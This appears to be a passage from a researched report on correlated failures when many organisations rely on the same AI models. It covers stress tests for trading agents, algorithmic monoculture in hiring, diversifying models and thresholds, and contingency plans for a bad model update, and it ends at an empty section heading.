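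The survey the Bank and the FCA published in October gives some idea of that authority. The categories overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent.

| What the firm's agents can do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The percentages are based on the 105 full responses, so 2% is about two firms. They also measure the share of firms rather than the share of money, and one large trading firm could matter more than all the others together.

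Barr likewise observed that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, but he was concerned that one flaw or manipulated input could affect many traders at once. 信報財經新聞 notes that about 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's stability report named AI as a major risk, though some may have meant high AI share prices rather than trading agents.

The 2007 mechanism can occur without AI, and parts of it are present in today's bond markets. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and that their selling contributed to a recent rise in French borrowing costs. The effect on other markets was limited. Agents that react in the same way would enter markets where many positions are already alike, so a stress test that starts with no existing positions or debt is too easy.

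Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, called in June for more advanced stress-testing tools, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *BoE*. In Project Logos, the Bank is trying to develop such tools with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, by putting AI agents in charge of portfolios in simulated markets.

### Designing the test

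An exchange, a regulator or a large firm could build a test from the parts that Ross and colleagues used, with the missing pieces added:

1. Check the simulator against history. Force one fund to sell in a market of indebted funds with similar holdings, and see whether losses spread as they did in 2007. Then try the careless order of 2010. If the simulated market absorbs both with ease, a pass means little. Change the names, dates and prices, because the models have probably read about both crashes.

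2. Add realistic participants. These include funds that face margin calls, investors who follow trends, and market makers that withdraw after losses. Include several assets, so that a fund can spread trouble by selling one to cover losses on another.

3. Set up the agents as firms really use them, with the same model versions, instructions, documents and limits. Give them different amounts of cash and shares. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, agents that started with identical portfolios reached their limits at about the same time, which made their trades more alike whatever the model.

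4. Raise the agents' share of trading from zero in steps of 10 or 20 percentage points. Do this once with a single model and once with the mixture of models in actual use.

5. Vary the false news. Change how many agents read it, how many of their sources repeat it, whether it tells them to trade, and whether they can open a document that contradicts it. Include ordinary commentary for comparison, and some true warnings. Without the warnings, an agent that ignored all bad news would pass.

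6. Run each combination hundreds of times. If a market survives all of three runs, the true chance of a crash could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After five clean runs the limit is 45%, and after 300 it is 1%.

7. Fix the pass criteria before seeing any results.

The table gives six tests. The limits shown are examples, and a regulator would have to set its own based on how much damage the market's users could bear.

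| Test | What happens | What to measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| True news | The asset's value rises by 20%, then falls by 25% | Time until the price is within 2% of the new value | No slower than without agents |
| False news | Most agents read the same false report | Tracking error | At most 1.5 times the level without agents |
| Forced sale | One indebted fund sells everything | Other funds that have to sell | None in 95% of runs |
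| Careless order | A program sells a fixed share of recent volume at any price | Deepest fall below the true value | Less than 10% in 99% of runs |
| Bad update | All agents on one model stop, or misread the same figure | Cost of trading and deepest fall | Cost no more than doubles, and the fall stays under 10% |
| Deposit trigger | A rival bank raises its rate, or a rumour spreads | Withdrawals against available cash, minute by minute | Cash never runs out |

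The tests should also be run in pairs, because market makers who would absorb a false report or a forced sale alone might withdraw if both happened at once. The results should show the worst 5% of runs separately, since an average over all runs would hide a rare collapse.

The most useful result is the agents' share of trading at which a market first fails. Suppose tracking error under false news is 4 with no agents, 4.3 when agents do 20% of the trading, 5.5 at 40% and 9 at 60%. With a limit of 6, the market passes at 40% and fails at 60%. If agents do 15% of the trading today, the regulator has some time. If they do 45%, it should immediately test shares between 40% and 60%. The regulator also needs to know what share of orders agents actually place, which it can't learn from a survey that counts firms. Exchanges could collect that figure by having firms mark each order that an agent places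 without human approval and record which model the agent runs on.

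## Checking whether the same people are failed everywhere

Correlated failure can harm people one at a time, which is harder to notice than a market crash because every organisation's figures look normal. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants, and everyone applies to all three. If the employers decide independently, all three reject 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of applicants. If they use the same model and cut-off, all three reject the same 40%. Each employer rejects 40% of applicants in both cases, so its own records don't show the difference.

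Three good employers would all turn down someone who can't do the job, so rejection everywhere isn't always a mistake. The harm falls on people whom every employer wrongly rejects, because applying elsewhere doesn't help them.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

Sharing an algorithm can also hurt the firms that use it, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, who works independently of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

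Suppose the pool contains one excellent candidate and two ordinary ones. Each firm's evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate. It uses the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. In this model, each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor.

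| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

A firm is more likely to hire the excellent candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, each has a 43.7% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 44.2% if neither does. The candidate is also worse off, because the chance that neither firm hires them rises from 11.6% to 12.7%.

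The difference arises when the first firm overlooks the excellent candidate. A second firm with its own evaluator gets a fresh opinion and corrects the mistake 73% of the time, compared with 68% for one that uses the algorithm and takes the next name on the same flawed list.

The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list.
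- The firm that chooses second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

The proof then takes four steps:

1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator.
2. Improve the algorithm until that firm would do equally well either way.
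3. At this point, a firm that shares the algorithm does exactly as well as one that uses its evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that is worse than if both firms used evaluators.
4. Improve the algorithm very slightly. Each firm now strictly prefers it, but both would still be better off if neither used it.

Some ranking models violate the first condition. In the Plackett–Luce model, the second name on a list is, on average, as good a choice as the highest-ranked remaining name on a fresh list, so sharing a list does no harm. With 15 candidates and a certain pattern of random errors, the second firm can do better by sharing. The proof needs the second condition to establish the loss in step 3. The harm also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, because a nearly perfect list has the two best candidates at the top.

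The loss is usually small. In two examples from Kleinberg and Raghavan, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4% with three candidates and about 0.2% with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind, and concludes that sharing doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. An assessor should still not treat each firm's successful test of an algorithm as proof that the whole market will choose better. A small average loss can also hide a large loss for the people whom every firm overlooks.

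### From a hypothesis to deployed systems

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get the same result, often a bad one, from many decision-makers. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that shared components, such as training data or a foundation model, cause it. Its experiments supported this for shared training data but gave mixed results for shared foundation models.

A year later, in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) looked for the pattern in commercial systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They examined three competing systems on each of 11 datasets. On every dataset, joint failures were more common than they would be if the systems failed independently. On recordings of spoken digits, for example, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%.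 All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their failures were independent.

When one system improved, the people whom every system had failed benefited little. Cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of those the system could have fixed, but only 10% of its gains on average. On one set of customer reviews, an Amazon system corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but created 78 new cases that all three got wrong.

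Toups and colleagues also compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models', so replacing software with people doesn't guarantee independent opinions. But the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicts on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. The difficulty of the images explains part of the overlap in the models' failures, because on images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together no more often than independent models would.

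In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models fell between behaving like one decision-maker and disagreeing so much that a person's result depends on which model an organisation happens to use. Their predictions were measurably alike, but people were rarely rejected by every model, and rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's predictions. This is less reassuring for someone who meets only a few models, since it is much easier to find one favourable model among 50 than among three. In a simulated labour market, Kim and colleagues did find applicants whom every model rejected.

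### Evidence from hiring in 2026

The best evidence so far comes from real job applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. For each position, a model either recommends an applicant or doesn't, and employers usually reject those it doesn't recommend.

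About 10% of the people who applied for four positions received no recommendation. If every position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants independently, that share would have been about 3%. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received none, but that is only about 21 people. Still, the researchers found more joint rejections than independent decisions would produce for every number of applications they examined.

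Employers sometimes shared a model, but few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. Shared input data probably matters more. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so every model that scored them in that time used the same record of their performance.

The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US employers, and found that joint rejections were as common as they would be if the employers had decided independently. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the fictional applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so competent recruiters would reject some of the same people even without shared software. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the rejections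 were mistakes.

They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, which fits Gorecki and Hardt's finding that complete exclusion is rare. But people apply for far fewer jobs than that. When the researchers simulated applications to positions related to those each person had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the share of applicants rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

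Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, may make language models agree more. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between two applicants for a vacancy, before and after post-training. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model's preference were a coin toss, the share would be about 1%.

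Most of the extra agreement seems to come from better judgement, since the post-trained models' choices followed skills and experience more closely. All ten models also judged the same pair of applicants, one of whom had to be rejected, so 17.3% isn't the share of people who would fail to get any of ten different jobs. The age gap is harder to justify, because the researchers changed only the names and graduation dates on the profiles, yet the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35.

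*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that models can be accurate overall and still all fail the same small group. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 people. A training set of 1,000 random people has a 37% chance of containing no one from the group, and a set of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If the group is missing, every model trained on that set may reject the group's qualified members, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from unqualified people.

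### Whether a shared model could wrong fewer people

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the problem. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. Their main reply is that the comparison of 6.4% with 40% assumes a different number of opportunities in each case. Suppose 100 people apply to three employers that have 20 jobs each. With a shared model, the same 60 people pass every screening and fill the 60 jobs. With independent models, about 94 people pass at least one screening, but 34 of them get no job, so 40 people are left without one in both cases.

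This argument is convincing for jobs and anything else in fixed supply. It doesn't work for medical diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't stop another from being diagnosed correctly. Loans fall somewhere in between, since a bank with money to spare can approve one more good borrower.

Where supply isn't fixed, a shared model might still fail fewer people if it is more accurate. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. Three clinics use separate models that each miss 10% of cases, independently of each other. A better model that all three could share misses 4%.

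| | Separate models | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients missed if each visits one clinic | 100 | 40 |
| Patients missed everywhere if each visits all three | 1 | 40 |

So the shared model is better for patients who get one opinion and worse for those who get three. Real models rarely err independently, which makes the difference in the second row smaller. On the spoken digits that Toups and colleagues studied, all three systems failed on the same 12.9% of recordings, while the best system failed on 21.7%. If everyone had switched to the best system, the number of recordings that no system understood would have been 1.7 times as high, rather than 40 times.

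Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared model could average many independent estimates. In their simulated hiring market, such a model chose better candidates than separate models did, and an ordinary shared model did worst. They leave open whether producing the independent estimates is practical.

They take more seriously the objection that an applicant whom nobody hires never gets the chance to prove the rejection wrong. In their simulations, decision-makers who pooled all their experience missed the better of two options more often than groups that learned separately. An organisation's usual performance data has the same gap, because it covers only the people the organisation accepted.

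### The audit

An auditor can look for these people by following the same cases across organisations:

1. Match the cases. A supplier that serves many organisations may already have an identifier for each person, as pymetrics did. Otherwise, a regulator could match coded identities, or the auditor could send one set of test files to every organisation's consultant.

2. Count the people whom every organisation they approached rejected. Count separately for those who made two applications, three and so on.

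3. Calculate how many to expect under independence. For each person, multiply the rejection rates of the organisations they approached, then add up the results for everyone.

4. Repeat the calculation within groups of similar cases, because organisations should agree about some people.

5. Break the results down by position or product, and by age, sex and ethnicity. In the pymetrics data, selection rates for the main racial groups looked acceptable under US guidelines when Bommasani and colleagues pooled all positions. Taken one at a time, 10.6% of positions had a significant shortfall for Black applicants.

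6. Ask experts to judge a random sample of the people rejected everywhere, mixed with some whom at least one organisation accepted. Don't tell the experts which is which.

7. Repeat the audit after major updates, and check how many of the people whom everyone had failed now get a correct decision somewhere.

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three lenders, which reject 20%, 30% and 40% of them. Under independence, all three would reject 24 people. The auditor finds 90, nearly four times as many. But 200 of the applicants recently defaulted on a loan, and the lenders reject 60%, 70% and 80% of that group, compared with 10%, 20% and 30% of the others. Recalculating within each group gives:

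| Applicants | Number | Expected to be rejected by all three | Actually rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 200 | 67 | 75 |
| No recent default | 800 | 5 | 15 |

The recent defaults explain most of the excess. The difference between 67 and 75 could easily be due to chance, but 15 rejections where the auditor expected 5 almost certainly isn't. The experts should start with those 15 people.

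The choice of groups can determine the result. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) found that estimates of excess agreement can virtually disappear depending on how the analyst defines independence and which models and cases they include. Grouping by recent default is reasonable because a recent default bears on whether someone will repay. But if the auditor grouped applicants by postcode, and all three lenders wrongly marked down the same district, the expected number of shared rejections would rise to match the actual number, and the table would no longer show the shared mistake. The auditor should therefore publish the figures with and without the grouping, and justify each factor used.

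## Making failures less shared

An audit can show that several consultants fail the same people, but the failures will continue until somebody changes what the consultants have in common. Organisations can vary the model, the instructions, the data, the contact between agents, the thresholds at which they act, or the timing of their actions. Each change adds expense, takes time or reduces accuracy, and prevents only some kinds of shared failure.

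### Different foundation models

If two consultants run on different models, one bad model update can't disable both, but their everyday mistakes may still overlap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve mostly small or older models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated majority votes among three or five programs. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved about a quarter of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models raised this to 44%, but no mixture beat the best single model.

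In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment, but had newer AI agents from several companies write the programs instead of students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the entry test. At least two of them failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

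Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 cases each, usually because two of their programs made the same geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle around three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. Another shared fault came from an unclear passage in the specification about angles. Using a different model is a poor remedy for that kind of fault. If an insurer's instructions don't say whether "water damage" includes floods, the insurer should rewrite them.

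Whether two models come from different suppliers is a poor guide to how much their errors differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. Pairing a model that often withheld a verdict with one that seldom did worked better, although the comparison covered only six arrangements.

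How similarly models perform also depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports that the results of Claude, GPT and Gemini models were positively correlated on route planning (0.38 to 0.50) but moved in opposite directions on a molecule-design task. A buyer should therefore choose models by testing them on its own work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends remeasuring the correlation after every model update.

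Choosing models by measured differences between them seems to help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten sets of questions. On the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. An organisation would need people to decide those extra cases, and would also have to pay for and test a second model.

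### When a weaker consultant helps

The least similar model on offer may also be less accurate. Suppose an electricity supplier's forecaster has a typical error of 100 megawatts, and the supplier plans to average its forecasts with those of a second forecaster. Neither has a constant bias. If the second has a typical error of s and their errors have correlation ρ, the average has a typical error of:

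√(100² + s² + 2ρ × 100 × s) / 2

| Second forecaster | Its typical error | ρ | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 |
| Equally good, very similar | 100 | 0.8 | 95 |
| Weaker, less similar | 120 | 0.3 | 89 |
| Much weaker, less similar | 170 | 0.3 | 111 |

The forecaster with an error of 120 megawatts improves the average more than the more accurate but very similar one does. The forecaster with an error of 170 megawatts makes the average worse than the original forecast alone, even though its ρ is also 0.3.

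The supplier could give the much weaker forecaster 17% of the weight instead of half, which would lower the combined error to about 96 megawatts. With the right weight, a weaker forecaster helps if ρ is below the better forecaster's typical error divided by the weaker one's, here 100/170, or 0.59. The supplier needs enough past forecasts to estimate that weight, and a poor estimate could cancel the small gain.

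In a simple majority vote, weak consultants count as much as strong ones. Suppose an insurer's best consultant is wrong on 5% of claims, and the insurer adds two weaker ones whose errors are independent. If each of those is wrong on 15% of claims, the majority is wrong on 3.5%. If each is wrong on 20%, the majority is wrong on 5.6%, so the insurer would do better to use only its best consultant.

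*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested every group of three models from a set of 15. On hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. Among models of similar accuracy, however, three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best single model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

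Before paying for a second consultant, the insurer can calculate the most its accuracy could improve. In the earlier test of 1,000 claims, the better consultant was wrong on 50 and both were wrong on 20. A method that picks one of their two answers can be right on at most 980 claims, 3 percentage points more than the better consultant alone.

### Repetition and the Six Sigma Agent

Another approach is to run many cheap agents and let them vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Lyzr, which makes software for AI agents. The system splits a job into small actions and gives each action to five agents, which can run on different models. It then groups answers with the same meaning and picks the largest group. If the vote is too close, it adds agents, up to 13.

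Patel and colleagues report that agents that are each wrong 5% of the time can together make only 3.4 errors per million actions, while costing 80% less than an expensive model. That error rate is the target in Six Sigma, a manufacturing method.

The argument assumes that one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely, and that when agents are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. The voting formula multiplies the agents' error rates, which is valid only if their errors are independent. The calculation for a whole job also assumes that its separate actions fail independently.

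The 3.4 is not a count of observed errors. Patel and colleagues say that their error rates follow from the voting formula, although for 13 agents that formula actually gives about 1 per million. Their own formula for correlated errors gives a far worse result:

group's error rate = (1 − ρ) × rate if errors were independent + ρ × one agent's error rate

They put ρ at about 0.08 for agents from different model families. The last term is then 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the target. Adding agents doesn't reduce this term, only the other one.

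Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a ρ of about 0.99. They reach this figure through an algebra mistake that gives 1 − ρ instead of ρ. Solving the formula correctly for 13 agents gives a limit on ρ of about 0.00005.

Voting can still catch mistakes that vary between runs. In one of the paper's examples, a single agent added up a column wrongly and the others outvoted it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't correct a bias that all the agents share. The system also adds agents only when the existing ones disagree, so a unanimous mistake brings no further checks.

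### Different instructions and roles

Changing an agent's instructions costs almost nothing, but usually does little to make its errors less like those of other agents. In the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing three styles of instruction raised the share of the possible gain that groups of three programs achieved from 41% to 44%. *MARS* (2025) found almost no benefit from telling some reviewers to be conservative and others aggressive. The aggressive reviewers sometimes criticised correct answers so much that the system changed them.

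More elaborate characters don't reliably help either. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models detailed human profiles, and the answers still clustered into a few types. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found no link between the variety of characters in a group and its performance.

A role may help more if it changes what the agent looks for. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, all running on the same model. The correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the set of questions. The advocate's and the expert's errors were more consistently correlated, at 0.67 to 0.93. An insurer could tell one agent to look for reasons to reject a claim, but it should measure how closely that agent's errors match the other agents' before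 counting it as a second opinion.

### Different data and news sources

A sceptical agent can do little if its only source is the same false report its colleagues read. The experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Song showed that shared inputs can make agents err or trade together.

Suppose three consultants each rely on a news feed that misreports 1% of events, and they vote on what happened. If they all read the same feed, the majority is wrong 1% of the time. With three unrelated feeds, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if two of the three feeds resell reports from one agency, the error rate goes back up to 1%, because that agency's mistakes reach two of the three consultants. Buyers should therefore check that feeds sold under different brands have separate original sources.

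A second source means another subscription and occasional delays while someone resolves disagreements. If it is less accurate than the first, the same trade-off applies as with a weaker consultant. When there are only two sources and they conflict, users can tell that something is wrong but not which source to believe.

### Separate groups

Agents can also make each other's errors more alike by talking. *The Interaction Tax* compared two methods, one in which agents interact and one that makes separate attempts and keeps the best. On routes through 100 stops, the interacting agents' results were 5% to 7% worse. But software can easily measure routes to find the best one. An organisation that can't tell which of several loan assessments is best won't get the same benefit from separate attempts.

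Separation duplicates work and prevents agents from correcting each other early. A reasonable compromise is to have each agent record its answer before seeing the others' and to have a checker with access to the original documents compare the answers. Larger barriers, such as separate networks for different departments, limit the spread of failures from one agent to another but not failures with a common cause, as in Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model.

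### Varied thresholds and staged actions

Even consultants with different opinions may act together if they follow the same automatic rules. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage people's savings. The market has 20 shares, whose price movements come from real US data from 1990 to 2022, and the agents control 5% of it in the main tests. The agents are simple programs rather than language models, but Kohli used measurements of real models to set how similar their views are.

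Each agent forms a view of the shares, adjusts its client's portfolio and runs a daily risk check. Half the agents sell shares when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve their client's shareholdings if the portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak. In the standard version, they all trade immediately.

With a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is:

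1 / {(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]}

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's circumstances, which Kohli set at 0.4. The share of the models' own variation that is common to all providers is c, set at 0.48 based on the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues. H is the chance that two clients use the same provider, which is 0.66 based on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. The result is about 2.0, and it would rise only to 3.5 even if no two clients shared a provider.

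Kohli then measured how far the agents' trading pushed the share index down over five-day periods. In the worst 1% of periods, it pushed the index down by more than about 1.4% to 2%, depending on the set of runs. The table shows how each preventive measure changed this threshold and clients' risk-adjusted yearly returns.

| Measure | Extreme selling | Clients' adjusted return, percentage points a year |
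|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No change | +0.03 |
| Much more personal advice | +6% | +0.41 |
| Large random changes to agents' views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Varied risk rules | −52% | −0.02 |
| Participation limit | −35% | 0.00 |
| Varied rules, five-day trades and the limit together | −63% | +0.36 |

The varied rules gave agents different thresholds for selling and different ways of estimating volatility. Once the agents' trading passed 20% of normal daily volume, the participation limit capped it at 10%. The limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because those measures had already spread out most of the selling.

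The mix of providers made no difference because an agent's opinion usually moves money from one share to another. Extreme selling happens only when many agents leave the whole market together, and the risk rules make them do that whichever model they use. Adding the ten providers and more personal advice to the three successful measures left the reduction almost unchanged, at 62%.

The best way to reduce extreme selling depended on the type of rule the agents followed. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the rules across agents cut extreme selling by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. All the agents still see a rise in volatility when trading is slower, but agents with different thresholds respond to it differently. When every agent instead sold after large losses, spreading trades cut extreme selling by 34%, and varying the rules made no clear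 difference because the clients' different portfolios already triggered those sales at different times.

Provider diversity still limits the damage when false information enters through one provider, for example from a compromised model or a poisoned document store that no other provider uses. Kohli fed the agents a false, pessimistic signal for five days. The agents' selling lowered the index by 1.05% when the signal affected a provider with 80% of clients, by 0.67% for a provider with 40%, and by 0.19% for one with 10%.

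If the same false report reached every provider, the fall was 1.2% to 1.3% whether the market was concentrated or had ten equal providers. The three measures that slow or separate selling cut the fall from 1.22% to 0.64% in the concentrated market. So a regulator worried about both risks needs varied providers as well as varied rules.

The 63% reduction stayed between 59% and 70% across 14 changes to the simulation's assumptions, such as the market's liquidity or the number of agents. Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents in control of 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points without the measures and by 2.5 with them, although the second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought back before the market reached it.

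No real data on such agents exist at this scale, so the percentages are only as reliable as the model, which leaves out bonds and any traders who might buy from the agents or sell ahead of them. The effect on clients is less certain than the effect on selling. Their gain of 0.36 points from the combined measures is barely distinguishable from zero, and in the 14 checks it could be positive or negative. Even if the average client loses nothing, someone whose agent takes five days to sell could lose heavily in a crash that lasts all week.

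Spreading trades over time can also fail to prevent crashes as the number of agents grows. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated agents that sell after reading a headline. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every 60 to 600 seconds, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs and 600 agents in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents, which had crashed the market in about nine out of ten runs with single orders. Larger groups could still cause a crash.

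Varied thresholds are useful outside finance too. If 20 hospitals all reorder a medicine when they have ten days' supply left, a national shortage could make them order on the same morning. Varying the trigger between eight and 15 days across the hospitals would spread the orders out. Hospitals that reorder early would pay for extra storage, and those that reorder late would have less time to find another supplier.

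### Choices for the five organisations

Each organisation in the running example should start with the shared dependency that could most harm it or those who rely on it.

| Organisation | Measure | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Ordinary software that checks scanned tables against their printed totals | A faulty document library would mislead any model | Staff time for tables without totals |
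| Insurer | Updates to model A a few days before the bank and the freight company | A bad update would then hit one firm first, and most claims can wait | Extra checks by staff during those days |
| Electricity supplier | A second weather feed with its own original forecast | A different model can't correct a wrong temperature it has no reason to doubt | A subscription, and a rule for when the feeds disagree |
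| Hospital group | More stock of essential medicines, and a way to sign in through another region | Its consultant can work correctly while deliveries fail or staff can't reach it | Storage, expired medicines and a second sign-in service |
| Freight company | A spare routing consultant on model B, outside the shared region | It could keep medicines moving if model A or the region failed | A second contract and regular practice in switching over |

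The bank's check follows Gradient Institute's advice to include genuinely different methods, such as fixed rules or human review. The insurer's head start works only if all three firms can lock the version of model A they use, and they should not delay urgent security fixes. The electricity supplier could also buy power in several smaller orders if its competitors use similar consultants, though it might pay more if prices rise between orders.

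The freight company should test its spare on real routes, because different models may plan them in similar ways. It should also keep model A for its main consultant. Switching that consultant to model B would leave only two of the five organisations on model A, but a bad update to model B could then disrupt both the hospital group's stock planning and its deliveries on the same day.

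## Containing a failure and settling who can act

Preventive measures make shared failures rarer, but organisations still need a plan for when one happens. Suppose a bad update to model A reaches the bank, the insurer and the freight company at nine on a Monday, causing their consultants to misread figures and addresses. By noon the bank has rejected sound businesses, the insurer has overpaid dozens of claims, and lorries carrying the hospital group's medicines have gone to the wrong depots.

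### Noticing a shared fault

A consultant's rejections, payments or errors will sometimes leave their normal range by chance. An alarm that goes off only when several consultants are outside their normal ranges at once gives far fewer false warnings. Suppose a regulator watches 20 consultants, and each is outside its normal range in 1% of hours. If they vary independently, three or more will be outside their ranges at the same time in about nine hours a year, and four or more in about one hour every three years. The real rate will be higher, because events such as public holidays affect many consultants together. The regulator should therefore check how often the alarm would have gone off over the past year.

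The dependency list then helps to find the cause. The bank and the insurer share both model A and a document library. The freight company shares only the model with them, and the hospital group shares only the library. If the freight company's consultant has also gone wrong and the hospital group's hasn't, the likely cause is model A. If the reverse is true, the library is more likely. No organisation can make this comparison from its own records, so they need to agree beforehand whom to call.

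### Limiting, then isolating

As soon as staff suspect a failure, they should lower the limits on what the consultants can do, even if they don't yet know the cause, since a lower limit does little harm if the alarm proves false. The insurer might let payments under €500 continue and hold the rest. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce this limit, because a model that misreads amounts can't reliably identify the payments above it.

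If the fault looks real, staff next isolate the consultant by switching off its outgoing messages, withdrawing its access to payments and blocking further updates. They save the logs and shared notes before anyone clears them, then warn everyone who has already received its output. A call from the freight company, for example, gives the hospital group time to find medicines elsewhere.

Stopping completely is safe for some services but harmful for others, so each organisation needs a temporary rule it can follow without any AI model.

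| Organisation | Temporary rule | Harm from a complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Staff decide urgent loans, and the rest wait | Low for a day or two |
| Insurer | Small claims go through, and staff check large ones | Low for most claims, high for people who need emergency housing |
| Electricity supplier | Buy what customers used on a similar day | High, because it would have to buy power at the last moment |
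| Hospital group | Repeat last week's order | High within days for medicines with little stock |
| Freight company | Run last week's routes, medicines first | High at once |

### Switching to a fallback

A fallback must not have the same fault as the system it replaces. Switching to the previous version of model A would help after a bad update, but not during an outage of the cloud region where both versions run. People are often the most independent fallback, but they are slow. If the insurer's consultant handles 2,000 claims a day and its staff can handle 300, the insurer should write a rule in advance for choosing those 300.

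The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden (2026) asked in *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, whether finance needs stronger fallbacks, and suggested three. Important firms might need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly on empty machines. One institution might also take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. Breeden was thinking mainly of cyberattacks. In an AI failure, the rescuing bank would also have to avoid relying on the model that had failed.

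### Reconciling records and restarting

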